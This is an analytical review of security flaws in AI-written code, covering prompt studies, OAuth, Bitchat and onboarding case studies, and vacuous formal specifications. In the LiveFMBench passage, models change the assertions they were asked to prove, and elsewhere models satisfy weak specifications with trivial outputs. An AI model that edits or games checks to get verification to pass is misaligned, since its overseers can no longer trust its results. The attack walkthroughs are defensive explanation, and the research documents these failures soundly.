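*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how the wording of a request affects the security of the code that models write. It used 150 Python cryptography tasks, each with three versions of the prompt. The neutral version asked for production-ready code. The insecure version included bad but plausible advice, such as turning off certificate checks for compatibility. The secure version required good practice and prohibited known mistakes. Seven models answered every prompt five times, and GPT-4o checked the answers for 58 types of vulnerability.

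Across all models, 76.9% of programs contained at least one vulnerability with the insecure prompt, 74.2% with the neutral one and 71.7% with the secure one. Asking for security lowered the rate by only 2.5 percentage points compared with a neutral request. The rate for GPT-5.1 fell from 68.8% to 64.0%, but the rate for GPT-5.1 Codex, a version specialised for programming, hardly changed (73.6% and 73.7%).

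The secure prompts often removed the flaw they targeted, but other flaws remained. A model told not to use a fixed IV might generate a random one and still omit authentication. Manolov and colleagues tentatively suggest that models satisfy the stated requirement without enforcing the wider conditions that make encryption secure.

Their measure also hides some of the benefit. It counts programs with at least one vulnerability, so a program that goes from three flaws to one still counts as vulnerable. This is sensible for deciding whether code is safe to use, since one flaw may be enough for an attacker, but poor for judging whether a prompt helped.

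The absolute rates may be unreliable. In a manual audit of 210 results, GPT-4o, the judge, was right about 86% of the time. The ranking is also odd, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 having the highest rate of vulnerable programs (89.1%) and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small and older model, the lowest (56.0%). One possible reason is that stronger models write longer programs, which contain more code for GPT-4o to flag. The comparison between prompts is more reliable if GPT-4o erred about equally often under all three.

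CIPHER's result seems to conflict with Lu's, where one general instruction reduced GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 18.9 points. The difference probably comes from both the models and the scoring. Lu's group looked for 13 well-known misuses in programs that each performed one function, while CIPHER used GPT-4o to flag any of 58 types, including minor ones such as a signature algorithm that is hard to replace later. Llama's improvement of 5.2 points is much closer to CIPHER's. The studies suggest that asking for security is worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, but that its effect depends heavily on the model and is strongest for flaws named in the request. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) changed a model's internal activations instead of its prompt, which raised the share of secure code by 5 to 15 percentage points.

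### The human baseline

People were making these mistakes long before AI assistants existed. Egele and colleagues collected Android apps from Google's store in 2012 and checked them against six rules, including bans on ECB, constant keys and constant IVs. Of the 11,748 apps they could analyse, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule.

Over two years, one open-source password manager's developer fixed one documented mistake after another and each time made a different one. The first version used ECB. The developer then switched to CBC but hard-coded a constant IV. A later version used random IVs but generated them with Java's ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one.

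Egele's 88% for human-written apps is a rate per app, and an app may call a cryptographic library many times, so the gap between it and the 36.6% for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that AI is much better. A high rate per app is compatible with a much lower rate per call. If each call had an independent 20% chance of misuse, an app with ten calls would have an 89% chance of at least one misuse (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

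Mousavi and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 Java projects on GitHub that gives a closer match. About 64% of the projects' uses of the standard cryptographic library were misuses, compared with 62% of GPT-4's programs for that library. They suggest that GPT-4 may have reproduced habits in its training data. This is plausible, but the similar averages are weak evidence because the projects and the test tasks did not use the same functions in the same proportions.

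Authorship also complicates the comparison, because much of an app's code comes from libraries that other people wrote. *Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications* (Muslukhov, Boshmaf and Beznosov, 2018) examined who was responsible for the misuses. Egele's group excluded apps whose only cryptography was in one of 11 common libraries, which solves only part of the problem.

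Not every misuse is a vulnerability. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) found misuses in 88% of 210 Java projects that used cryptography. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 74% of the reports they could judge were correct, but some of those misuses were harmless. One project, for example, used a broken hash function (which reduces data to a short fingerprint) only to detect file changes. In a similar check, described in Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities*, researchers examined 28 flagged apps and found that 14 were open to attack. Misuses are easier to judge in the AI studies because their tasks state a security purpose.

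A fair comparison would give people and models the same tasks, library, documentation and instructions, and would score all the code the same way without revealing who wrote it. Acar, Backes and colleagues have already run the human part of such an experiment in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They assigned 256 Python programmers to one of five libraries and gave them short tasks such as generating a key and encrypting a text. In 78 of 396 tasks (20%), the programmer believed the code was secure when it was not.

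Among working solutions, the odds of a secure one were almost 25 times as high with Keyczar, a library designed to leave programmers few choices, as with PyCrypto, the most popular library. The Keyczar estimate rests on few solutions because most people could not get the library to work. Still, if people and models used different libraries, a comparison of their code could easily reflect the choice of library rather than who wrote the code.

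Mousavi's group adapted 30 of their 48 tasks from earlier studies of human programmers, so researchers could give current models the original tasks and score the models' and the programmers' answers by the same rules.

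## Protocol designs that cite the standard and omit its checks

A program can avoid every misuse described in the last section and still send one person's data to another, because a protocol's security also depends on each party checking that the messages, keys and names it receives belong together. Nobody appears to have measured how often AI-written protocols omit these checks. Most of the published evidence comes from individual cases, three of which are documented well enough to follow step by step.

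### Cloudflare's OAuth library

OAuth is a standard that lets an app act for a user without learning the user's password. Suppose someone wants a calendar app to read her email. In the most common version of OAuth:

1. The app sends her browser to the email provider's login server, with the app's ID and a return address called the redirect_uri.
2. She logs in and approves the app.
3. The server sends her browser to the return address with a short-lived code.
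4. The app sends the code to the server and gets an access token in exchange.
5. The app presents the token whenever it reads her email.

The app registers its return addresses in advance, and the server must check the address in step 1 against that list. The app's ID is public, so anyone can write a login link that combines the real ID with a different address. If the server doesn't check the address, it will send the code there. *Automated Repair of OpenID Connect Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) lists poorly protected return addresses among the common bugs in OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, because an attacker who intercepts the code can use it to get a token.

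PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code less useful. The app generates a random secret for each login, sends only a hash of it in step 1, and reveals the secret in step 4. The server hashes the secret and checks that the two hashes match, so a thief who has only the code cannot complete step 4. *interID* (2026), a paper on an identity-checking service, describes PKCE as binding the login request to the token exchange. PKCE does not replace the address check, because an attacker who starts the login himself also chooses the secret.

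In early 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare built *workers-oauth-provider*, a library that adds an OAuth server to programs on its platform. The library is part of Cloudflare's framework for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects AI assistants to outside tools. In the README, Cloudflare told developers that their code would receive users' details already authenticated, with "No need to perform any checks of your own."

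The evidence of AI authorship is stronger here than in the other two cases because the library's makers announced it. Anthropic's Claude helped write most of the library and Cloudflare's engineers reviewed the output thoroughly, according to the README. According to a README passage that gregorywegory quoted on the forum Hacker News, the library was not "vibe coded", and security experts checked every line against the relevant RFCs, the documents that define internet standards. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2025), the main developer, Kenton Varda, estimated that the work took a few days instead of weeks or months. He considered it close to an ideal use of AI because both the standard and the platform were well known.

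On 30 April 2025, Cloudflare disclosed two vulnerabilities in the library. According to Cloudflare's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), the library checked the return address only in step 4. The check in step 1 matters much more, because by step 4 the server has already sent the code. An attack also required that the program built on the library automatically approve any app the user had approved before, as many programs do. If the user then visited a malicious site, the attacker could steal her credentials and impersonate her.

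The second vulnerability was in the library's PKCE check. Cloudflare's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) reports that an attacker could cause the server to skip it. PKCE was optional in OAuth 2.0, but the draft of OAuth 2.1 requires it, and the MCP specification requires OAuth 2.1. Cloudflare rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10, while the US standards agency NIST rated it 9.8. They used different versions of the scoring system, but NIST also assumed a severe loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's rating seems too high, because the check matters only once an attacker has obtained an authorization code.

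Cloudflare fixed both flaws in version 0.0.5. Its advisory, *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025), gave no workaround for the PKCE flaw, so developers had to update their own servers. The names of those who found the flaws are not public.

The missing address check is a known flaw. Cloudflare's record describes it as a basic mistake that the standard covers extensively. According to an unusual note, the library's author knew the requirement and had thought about it a lot, but forgot to make sure the check was in the code: "he knew what he was doing but flubbed it". Kabanov's models made the same kind of slip.

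The fault therefore lies with the human review as well as the model. Experts may have reviewed every line, as claimed, and still not noticed the missing check, because finding it requires going through the standard and looking for the code that meets each requirement. Cloudflare's engineers said they had compared the code with the standards, but they still missed a requirement that one of them knew well.

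### What an OAuth specialist found

Neil Madden, who wrote a book on API security and spent years in the OAuth working group, looked briefly at the library in June 2025, after the two fixes. He was fairly impressed at first. The code was well structured, and he especially liked how the library encrypted stored data, although the engineers, not Claude, designed that part.

Claude's first attempt at implementing this design had a serious flaw, which the engineer caught. The library encrypts a user's data with one key and then encrypts that key so that only someone with a valid token can recover it. Claude used a hash of the token as the key for this second encryption. But the library already used the same hash as the token's ID and stored it beside the encrypted key, so anyone who could read the database could have decrypted everything. The README's statement that the library stores only hashes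 of secrets would have been true of this version too, even though this hash needed to be kept secret.

The engineer told Claude to compute the two values differently. Claude then proposed a deliberately slow method meant for weak passwords. This would have wasted computing time on long random tokens, and the engineer replaced it too. Madden doubted that someone with less cryptography experience would have spotted the first problem.

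Other mistakes got through, including one in Claude's first version, which generated random tokens in which some characters were more likely than others. In the classic form of this bug, a program takes a random byte, which has 256 possible values, and uses the remainder after division by 62 to choose a letter or digit. Since 256 = 4 × 62 + 8, eight characters are each 25% more likely than any of the others. This loses less than a hundredth of a bit of randomness per character, which fits Madden's view that the bias was not exploitable. Still, a careful reviewer should have recognised the bug.

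The engineers had also added an old form of OAuth, which version 2.1 removes, to support apps that cannot keep a secret. They apparently did this because Claude suggested it, although PKCE already made it unnecessary. The tests covered basic functions but did not check each of the standard's requirements. Madden also criticised a permissive setting for requests from other websites, but the project's history showed that humans had chosen it.

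He doubted that experienced security professionals had reviewed every line. On the first day, one developer made 21 changes directly to the main version, with no sign of code review. Varda, replying to srhtftw on Hacker News, counted about five days of heavy work on the library. Reviewers may have worked without leaving a trace in the project's history, but five days is not much time to check an OAuth server against its standards.

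Madden would not recommend the library yet. But he thought a human would probably have done no worse, and he pointed out that popular answers on the programming site Stack Overflow contain many of the same mistakes. Servers written in other ways have them too. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) classifies nine types of flaw, including poor checking of return addresses and ways to weaken or avoid PKCE, without singling out AI-written code.

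Cloudflare has since tightened its advice on the automatic approval that made the first attack possible. In its current documentation, it tells developers they must ask the user before authorising a client, on a page that shows where the tokens will go.

### Bitchat

In July 2025, Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey released Bitchat, an app that sends encrypted messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth. He published the code and a white paper describing the protocol. According to Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2025), Bitchat used X25519 to agree on keys and AES-GCM to encrypt messages, both respected standard choices.

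Each user had a permanent identity key. When a user marked a contact as a favourite, the app saved that contact's key. The app also made temporary keys for each conversation, so that someone who obtained one conversation's keys could not read the others. The white paper did not explain how the identity key was tied to the temporary keys, and Hackaday points out that nothing tied them together.

The security researcher Alex Radocea showed that this allowed impersonation. Suppose Bob has marked Alice as a favourite:

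1. An impostor contacts Bob and presents Alice's public identity key, which is not a secret, together with temporary keys of his own.
2. Bob's app recognises Alice's identity key and accepts the temporary keys as hers.
3. Bob writes to "Alice", and the app encrypts his messages with keys that the impostor holds.

The impostor did not need the secret half of Alice's identity key. He would have failed if the app had required her to sign the temporary keys with it. As in the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which left out a name, the encryption worked but did not establish who was at the other end.

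Trail of Bits' *Building secure messaging is hard* agreed that these were fundamental design flaws and advised people not to use Bitchat for sensitive messages, but it objected to the suggestion that Dorsey did not take security seriously. He had published everything a reviewer needed, warned prominently that nobody had reviewed the app's security, and fixed a separate memory bug in under four hours. But he had also promoted Bitchat for protests in Kenya, where users might well need the protection he had warned them not to expect. When Radocea first asked how to report a vulnerability, the ticket was closed without comment, although the project later reopened it and added instructions.

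Trail of Bits was harsher about some of the press coverage. One technology site compared Bitchat's security favourably with that of WhatsApp and Signal's peers, based on the features that the app listed. A design with a missing connection can still provide such a list.

Within about a week of the criticism, Dorsey announced that he had moved Bitchat to Noise, a published framework of ready-made key exchanges. The revised white paper from BitChat (2025) specifies a three-message exchange called XX. It relies on Diffie-Hellman key agreement, in which each party combines its own secret key with the other's public key and both get the same result. The exchange does this three times:

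- Alice's temporary key with Bob's temporary key
- Alice's permanent key with Bob's temporary key
- Alice's temporary key with Bob's permanent key

All three results go into the keys for the conversation. An impostor who has only copied Alice's public key cannot compute the second result, so he cannot complete the exchange as Alice.

Noise proves that the other party holds a particular private key, but not that the key belongs to Alice. The revised white paper tells users to compare key fingerprints in person or through another channel. Trail of Bits notes that most users of Signal, a much more mature messaging app, rarely do the equivalent check.

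The new exchange also did not protect every part of the app. *BitChat cache poisoning* describes a flaw that let the iPhone version accept and store unsigned packets, then pass them on to other phones as genuine. The white paper's packet format makes the signature field optional.

AI probably wrote much of Bitchat's code, but the evidence doesn't establish whether it wrote the white paper or chose the faulty key scheme. Radocea only suspected that Dorsey had vibe coded the app. Gizmodo's *Jack Dorsey Drops His Second New App in a Week* reports that Dorsey built it with Goose, Block's AI coding assistant. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*, the host also named the first version of Bitchat as an example of Goose's use.

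Dorsey described Bitchat as a weekend project for exploring Bluetooth networks and encryption. He said the basic functions "worked within a day" but the security was "in no way robust or thought through enough". Trail of Bits quotes no remarks from him about AI. Block's *Jack Dorsey's Vibe Coding Tips* recommends resisting the urge to look at generated code before submitting it, but that advice came from watching him build a feature for Goose, so it is weak evidence about how he made Bitchat.

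### Sygnia's onboarding case

The third case involves no named protocol, but the application still had to determine who was connecting to it. In July 2026, the security company Sygnia described a test of a financial institution's system for signing up new customers. Tarre (2026) reports in *Sygnia finds AI onboarding flaw exposing client data* that the institution managed $2 billion for its clients and had developed the software largely with Claude.

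Applicants often stop halfway and come back later, before they have an account or password, so the system gave them temporary access tokens. According to The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath*, the plan covered expiry times, rate limits, audit logs and detection of suspicious activity.

To issue or restore a token, though, the system required only the applicant's GUID, a long identifier for one database record. Anyone who had another applicant's GUID could get a token for that person's application, which included their Social Security number, financial details and data on co-applicants. A GUID may be hard to guess, but programs often put such identifiers in web addresses and logs, where other people can see them, so having one doesn't prove that someone is allowed to open the record.

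None of the other controls can correct this, because the system has already given the token to the wrong person. An expiry time limits how long that person has access, and a log may help investigators afterwards. The weakness is well known, and the CWE lists access to another person's record through a user-supplied identifier as CWE-639.

A language model found the flaw when Sygnia had it search parts of the code for mistaken assumptions about trust. The published accounts do not describe how the institution fixed it. Sygnia's general advice is to require independent proof that the requester is the applicant, and to test that one applicant cannot access another's record.

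It also advises developers to put these requirements in the prompt, because "temporary access tokens for applicants" is an incomplete instruction. That seems sensible but may not be enough. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Tenzai tested five coding agents and found improper authorisation among their most common problems. A talk abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026), which appears to describe the same tests, says the agents struggled with complex authorisation rules despite clear and detailed guidance in the prompts.

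The case is weaker evidence than the other two. Sygnia did not name its client, so outsiders cannot examine the code or confirm how much of it Claude wrote. It also did not publish the prompts, so it is unclear whether the developer asked only for tokens and got them, or asked for proof of identity and did not get it. Sygnia launched a service for testing AI applications on the same day.

### The missing binding

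Each system had the recognisable parts but lacked a binding between them. A binding is cryptographers' term for a check that ties two things together so that an attacker cannot swap either one. Cloudflare's server did not tie the return address to the app at the start of a login. Bitchat did not tie the temporary keys to the identity key, and the onboarding system did not tie the person making the request to the record.

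A missing binding is easy to overlook because a binding often has no name that a reader can search for, as they could for AES-GCM, OAuth or rate limiting. For example, the requirement that Alice's identity key authenticate her temporary keys is a relation between two parts of the protocol, and it may take up a single line of code. As with cryptographic misuse, ordinary tests with honest users don't reveal its absence.

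Even a binding with a well-known name can fail. Cloudflare's library included PKCE, one of the few such bindings, but an attacker could still bypass it. Similarly, a developer can write a correct authorisation check but never connect it to the requests it should control, and simple pattern-matching scanners do not trace that connection. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, an account of tests by the security company DryRun, reports that many of the flaws in code from AI agents were logic and authorisation flaws of this general kind.

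The pattern of missing bindings fits what Manolov and colleagues suggested about cryptographic code, and reviewers can use it to decide where to look. But it does not show that AI omits bindings more often than people do, because nearly any authentication flaw involves some kind of missing binding, including flaws that people introduced long before AI assistants existed.

### Cases without a rate

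These three cases can't show how often AI-written protocols have such flaws. They became public because somebody looked for a flaw and found one, and nobody knows how many other AI-written protocols were checked as closely and passed. Cloudflare and Dorsey also attracted far more scrutiny than most developers would.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) comes closest to a count. The experiment compared programmers who used GitHub Copilot with programmers who worked without it. One task was to add a Google login through OAuth. The researchers found six types of critical misuse. All six occurred in the group without AI, and five of them also occurred in the Copilot group.

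Two of the misuses were missing bindings. No program in either group used PKCE or the state parameter. The state parameter is a random value that ties the server's reply to the browser session in which the login began. Without it, an attacker can trick a user's browser into completing a login that the attacker started. Every program did use the authorisation code version of OAuth, which is generally the secure choice.

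This is stronger evidence of the pattern than another anecdote would be, and it gives no sign that Copilot made these omissions more common. But because the omission rate was 100% in both groups, the experiment could have detected only a benefit on those two points, not a harm. It also tested whether programmers could use an existing protocol, which is a different skill from designing one.

No published study seems to have asked AI models to design protocols and then counted the known attacks that worked against them. Recent research that combines language models with protocol verification mostly starts from an existing protocol. *MASTA* (2026), for example, uses several AI agents to turn a written description into a model that the Tamarin prover can check, and tests whether that model reveals vulnerabilities the researchers deliberately introduced. This measures how well AI can represent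 sound and faulty protocols, but not how often it would design faulty ones.

A direct experiment would be to give models and human designers the same security goals and threat model, have them write protocols, and search every design for published attacks. Tools for this search exist, but translating each design into a form they accept is difficult because a written design usually leaves some checks unstated. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) still considers language models unreliable at generating code for the Tamarin prover directly from a description, and proposes an intermediate version that people can inspect. If the translator added a check that the designer had forgotten, the prover would report a vulnerable protocol as secure.

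## Formal specifications that pass the verifier and miss the requirement

A prover given the wrong protocol can return a correct proof about it, and a verifier can likewise accept an ordinary program because it meets the wrong specification. Suppose a method should return the largest number in a list, so that [5, 3, 7] gives 7. If its postcondition is "the result is at least 0" and its only line returns 0, the verifier accepts the method because 0 is at least 0.

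The verifier worked correctly. The postcondition never refers to the list, so the proof doesn't depend on what the list contains. A full postcondition needs two parts: the result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger. For [5, 3, 7], a method could return 3 if only the first part were required, or 1,000 if only the second were. Returning 0 breaks both parts, so a verifier with the full postcondition would reject the method.

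Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use this example to separate three questions about machine-checked code:

- Does the verifier accept the program?
- Does the proof refer to the specification?
- Does the specification match the requirement?

A specification is called faithful if it agrees with the requirement behind it. Many published evaluations report only the verifier's acceptance rate, which does not measure faithfulness.

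### Proofs that never mention the specification

Vempaty and colleagues propose a simple reference check for systems that keep the specification in one Dafny file and the program in another. The specification file defines predicates (named conditions that are either true or false) and functions. A method passes if at least one of its postconditions names a predicate or function from that file. The check only reads the code and takes less than ten milliseconds.

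Suppose the specification file defines a predicate, MaxCorrect, that states both requirements for the largest number. A method without a postcondition can pass the verifier, but it fails the reference check because nothing connects it to MaxCorrect. If MaxCorrect only requires the result to be at least 0, a method that names it and returns 0 can pass both the verifier and the reference check.

Vempaty's group tried the check on a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025. In that pipeline, a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. The group rebuilt the pipeline with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each problem in three collections of short programming exercises.

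| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that pass the reference check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, the verifier accepted nearly everything, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function in the specification. Another 3.4% had a postcondition with no such reference. The remaining 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier proved properties such as well-formedness and termination but nothing general about the programs' output.

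Of the 9,448 accepted LiveCodeBench programs that the group could run, about 38% failed the tests. On HumanEval, which is easier, about 93% of the accepted programs passed the basic tests.

The paper's title suggests that the other 98% of proofs were empty, but its text is more careful. A proof can lack a reference to the specification file without being empty. For example, a method that should double x can have the complete postcondition "the result equals 2 × x" and still fail the reference check because it names nothing from that file. The check can also wrongly pass a method if the predicate it names is always true.

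The prompt also explains much of the result. Vempaty and colleagues copied it word for word from Li's example prompt, which did not ask for postconditions. It showed a method with none, followed by expected results for sample inputs, and Opus 4.7 produced the same pattern. Dafny assumes these expected results hold during verification and tests them only when the program runs.

The 1.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model writes an empty specification when someone asks for a real one. Vempaty and colleagues seem right to blame the metric rather than Li's pipeline. A reader who sees "99.1% verified" will naturally assume the verifier checked the answers.

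Programs with a postcondition also passed the tests less often than programs without one (80.2% versus 94.2% on HumanEval). The experiment did not control for problem difficulty, and the model may have written postconditions more often for hard problems, so this difference does not show that writing specifications makes code worse.

### Specifications that accept wrong answers

Vempaty's group also built its own pipeline, in which separate AI agents write the specification, the program and the proof. In an early audit, about 27% of the components the verifier had accepted failed the reference check, although the group says it would need the original records to confirm this figure. The group then made the check compulsory, so every verified component now passes it.

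On 208 basic programming problems in Rust, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) still failed hidden tests. On 687 harder problems from a benchmark called VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. These failures make up only 6.0% and 3.3% of all attempts, because many attempts never produced a fully verified program. The higher rates are the relevant ones for somebody who relies on verification, because they use only the verified programs.

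Test results don't prove whether a specification was weak or strong. A test may fail because the compiler that turns Dafny into Rust introduced an error, or because the test itself is wrong. Correct code can pass the tests even if the specification was too weak to rule out incorrect code.

Post2Exe, a check that Xie and colleagues developed for VeriContest, avoids this problem by testing the postcondition directly. It turns the postcondition into a small program that takes an input and a proposed output and returns true or false. It then runs the program on correct outputs, which the postcondition should accept, and wrong ones, which it should reject. For the input [5, 3, 7] and the wrong output 0, the postcondition "at least 0" returns true, which shows that it is too weak.

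Vempaty and colleagues applied Post2Exe and a precondition check to the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed both checks. The code and proofs had already passed their own checks, so the other 781 programs presumably had a faulty precondition or postcondition, a much higher rate than the hidden tests suggested. Post2Exe can also miss weaknesses, because it detects only those that one of its wrong outputs happens to expose.

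Sometimes a model finds the weakness itself. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for a program with a proof, which they call vericoding. One specification, taken from an existing benchmark, describes a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, so that [5, 3, 5, 2] becomes [2, 3, 5]. It requires the result to be in order and adds this condition for every number x:

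x is in the result ⟺ (x is in the input, and x appears exactly once in the result)

A model wrote a function that always returns the empty list, and proved that it met the specification. The specification required the result to be in order, and required a number x to be in the result if and only if it appears there exactly once. An empty list is in order, and it meets the second condition because it contains no numbers, which makes both sides false for every x. The specification should have required x to be in the result if and only if it is in the input, and separately that no number appears in the result more than once.

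Bursuc's group inspected five random successes for each language and source of problems. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a language model had translated badly from another language. One bad translation replaced a detailed definition of valid input with "true". The rates for the whole benchmark are probably lower, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy and so turn up more often among the successes.

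In these cases the model at least had to accept the specification as given. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) tested what happens when a model can edit the statement it has to prove. The study used 630 C programs, each with an assertion, which is a condition that must hold at a particular point in the program. Models had to add the specifications a verifier would need to prove the assertion, then return the program. The study covered 15 configurations of open models, including some models tested both with and without reasoning.

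Every configuration sometimes returned a different program or assertion, at rates from 9% to 73% depending on the model and the set of programs. When Xu and colleagues stopped counting these answers as successes, accuracy fell by about a fifth on average. The first-attempt success rate of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on the older programs fell from 11.6% to 4.3%.

In one example, the original assertion required every element of an array to be 0, and the model replaced it with one that allowed a 1 at some positions. Xu and colleagues call this cheating, but the change made no difference in that program because its array had fewer than 100,000 elements and the new assertion allowed a 1 only after position 16 million. Other edits changed only the style, such as turning a variable into a named constant. So the edit rate overstates how often models made the task easier. Still, a proof of an edited assertion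 is no evidence for the original until someone compares the two, which can be automated.

### Specifications copied from faulty code

People usually verify a program because they don't know whether it is correct. But most research on AI-written specifications has started from correct programs, where a specification that describes the code also describes the requirement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used 1,403 C programs, 500 correct and 903 wrong, that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems.

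Three models received each program and its requirement and wrote a formal specification, without being told whether the program was correct. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then checked the program against the specification. An incorrect program should fail against a faithful specification, so a pass suggests that the specification misses the requirement.

A failure isn't necessarily good, though, because Frama-C also fails if the specification is mistaken or the proof is too hard to find. Wang's group therefore ran each wrong program on up to 40 contest tests, with its specification turned into checks that operate during the run. The researchers counted how many of the program's wrong answers the specification accepted, and how many of its right answers it rejected. They then sorted the specifications as follows:

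- **Correct:** verification fails, and the specification accepts fewer than 60% of the wrong answers.
- **Wrong:** verification fails, but the specification accepts at least 60% of the wrong answers.
- **Weak:** verification passes, and the specification accepts at least 60% of the wrong answers and rejects at most 10% of the right ones.
- **Misled:** verification passes, but the specification accepts fewer than 60% of the wrong answers or rejects more than 10% of the right ones.

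They left a specification unclassified if too few tests ran or too many timed out. The table shows the results for the 903 wrong programs.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications with valid syntax | 490 | 727 | 513 |
| Correct | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |

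Each model wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. GPT-5.5 wrote far more specifications with valid syntax than the other models, but hardly more correct ones. It may have done better than the table shows, because its specifications were often too complex for the tests to classify.

Frama-C accepted a wrong program in 185 of the 1,730 cases with valid syntax (11%). Of those 185 specifications, 111 were misled, meaning they copied the faulty code, and 74 were weak, meaning they required too little.

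The sorting rule is a questionable way to tell these two causes apart. If Frama-C has proved that a program meets its specification, running the program on an allowed input should not violate the postcondition. A specification that exactly copied the faulty code would therefore accept all of the code's answers, right and wrong, and the rule would label it "weak". The "misled" label seems to require something else, such as a precondition that excludes some of the test inputs.

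The researchers' own reading of 150 specifications is better evidence. They labelled 48 as misled and 27 as weak, nearly the same proportion. False passes made up a much larger share of their sample than of the full results, but this shouldn't much affect the comparison between the two labels.

One of the study's correct programs suggests why copying is so common. It used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 to count the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and grows at each step by adding every neighbouring cell. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 put the same formula in the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. Given the requirement as well, GPT-5.5 described the growth step by step. That specification was arguably more faithful to the requirement, but Frama-C could not prove that the formula followed from it.

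If the programmer had forgotten the "+ 1", a postcondition copied from the code would still have passed. Across the 500 correct programs, specifications passed 22.7% of the time when the models saw only the code and 18.5% when they also saw the requirement, so rewarding verifier acceptance would favour copying the code.

False passes were rare among all specifications but made up a large share of the passes. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, Frama-C accepted 73 correct programs and 83 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted programs were wrong. The figures were 78 and 69 for DeepSeek-v4-pro, and 126 and 33 for GPT-5.5. The benchmark contains more wrong programs than correct ones, which inflates these shares. With equal numbers of each, about 39% of GPT-5.4-mini's passes would be false, 33% of DeepSeek's and 13% of GPT-5.5's.

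Wang and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method. The model worked out the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone, then revised its specification using feedback from Frama-C. A language model decided when to stop, and could do so even if verification still failed. For correct programs, the success rate rose from 18.5% to 24.3%. For wrong programs, the share with a correct specification rose from 25.0% to 29.5%, but the revisions reduced GPT-5.5's count from 256 to 251. Its results peaked after one round of revision and then declined. When verification fails, the model has to decide whether the specification or the program is at fault, because revising the specification until it passes is a mistake if the program is wrong.

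HoarePrompt, an informal method, did better at telling correct programs from wrong ones. It has a model describe in ordinary language what is true after each step of a program, then judge whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong programs) was 91%. Wang's group reports 26% for GPT-5.5's basic formal specifications, which is worse than guessing.

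That comparison is unfair to the formal method because the 26% figure counts every wrong program without a correct specification as approved, even when Frama-C rejected the program. If only a pass counts as approval, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy is about 61%. This is still far below HoarePrompt's, mainly because Frama-C could not verify most of the correct programs.

All three models ran with reasoning turned off, and newer models may well do better. The programs were also short, with unusually precise requirements. A vaguer requirement would give a model less to compare with the code, which could make copying more common.

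### Security claims that hold because nothing happens

The studies in this section so far test functional correctness, or whether a program computes the right answer, but not whether it resists an attacker. A specification can be functionally complete and still leave out security. For example, a program with a hard-coded key or a repeated nonce satisfies a postcondition that decryption must return the original message, just as it passes the equivalent test.

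Models for Tamarin and ProVerif do cover security, because they describe many runs of a protocol and an attacker who takes part in them. The modeller writes rules for what each party can do and marks events such as "A starts a run with B". An authentication claim has the form "whenever B finishes a run with A, A has started a run with B". Like the specification that accepted an empty list, this claim can hold trivially, because it cannot fail if B never finishes a run.

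Suppose someone models the original Needham-Schroeder protocol but makes B's last step depend on a record that no earlier step creates. B can then never finish, so Tamarin can prove authentication for the protocol that Lowe broke.

Leaving out one of the attacker's abilities can have the same effect. If the modeller describes every message and step correctly but assumes, as Needham and Schroeder did, that all users are honest, Lowe's attack cannot occur in the model and Tamarin can again prove the claim.

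An executability check catches the unreachable step by having the tool search for at least one run in which honest parties complete the protocol. It doesn't reveal the missing attacker, because honest runs complete without one. To find that omission, a person has to compare the model with the intended threat model.

In an early study from 2024, Curaba and colleagues tested language models with Tamarin. They wrote 15 new protocols, each with a flaw, and gave the models each protocol in a compact notation with a security property that it violated. The language models had to complete a Tamarin model and find the attack. The published results cover part of the collection and are mostly descriptive. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did best of the five models, but none scored perfectly. The output of OpenAI's o1-preview showed good knowledge of protocol security, but the model often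 failed to turn it into working Tamarin code.

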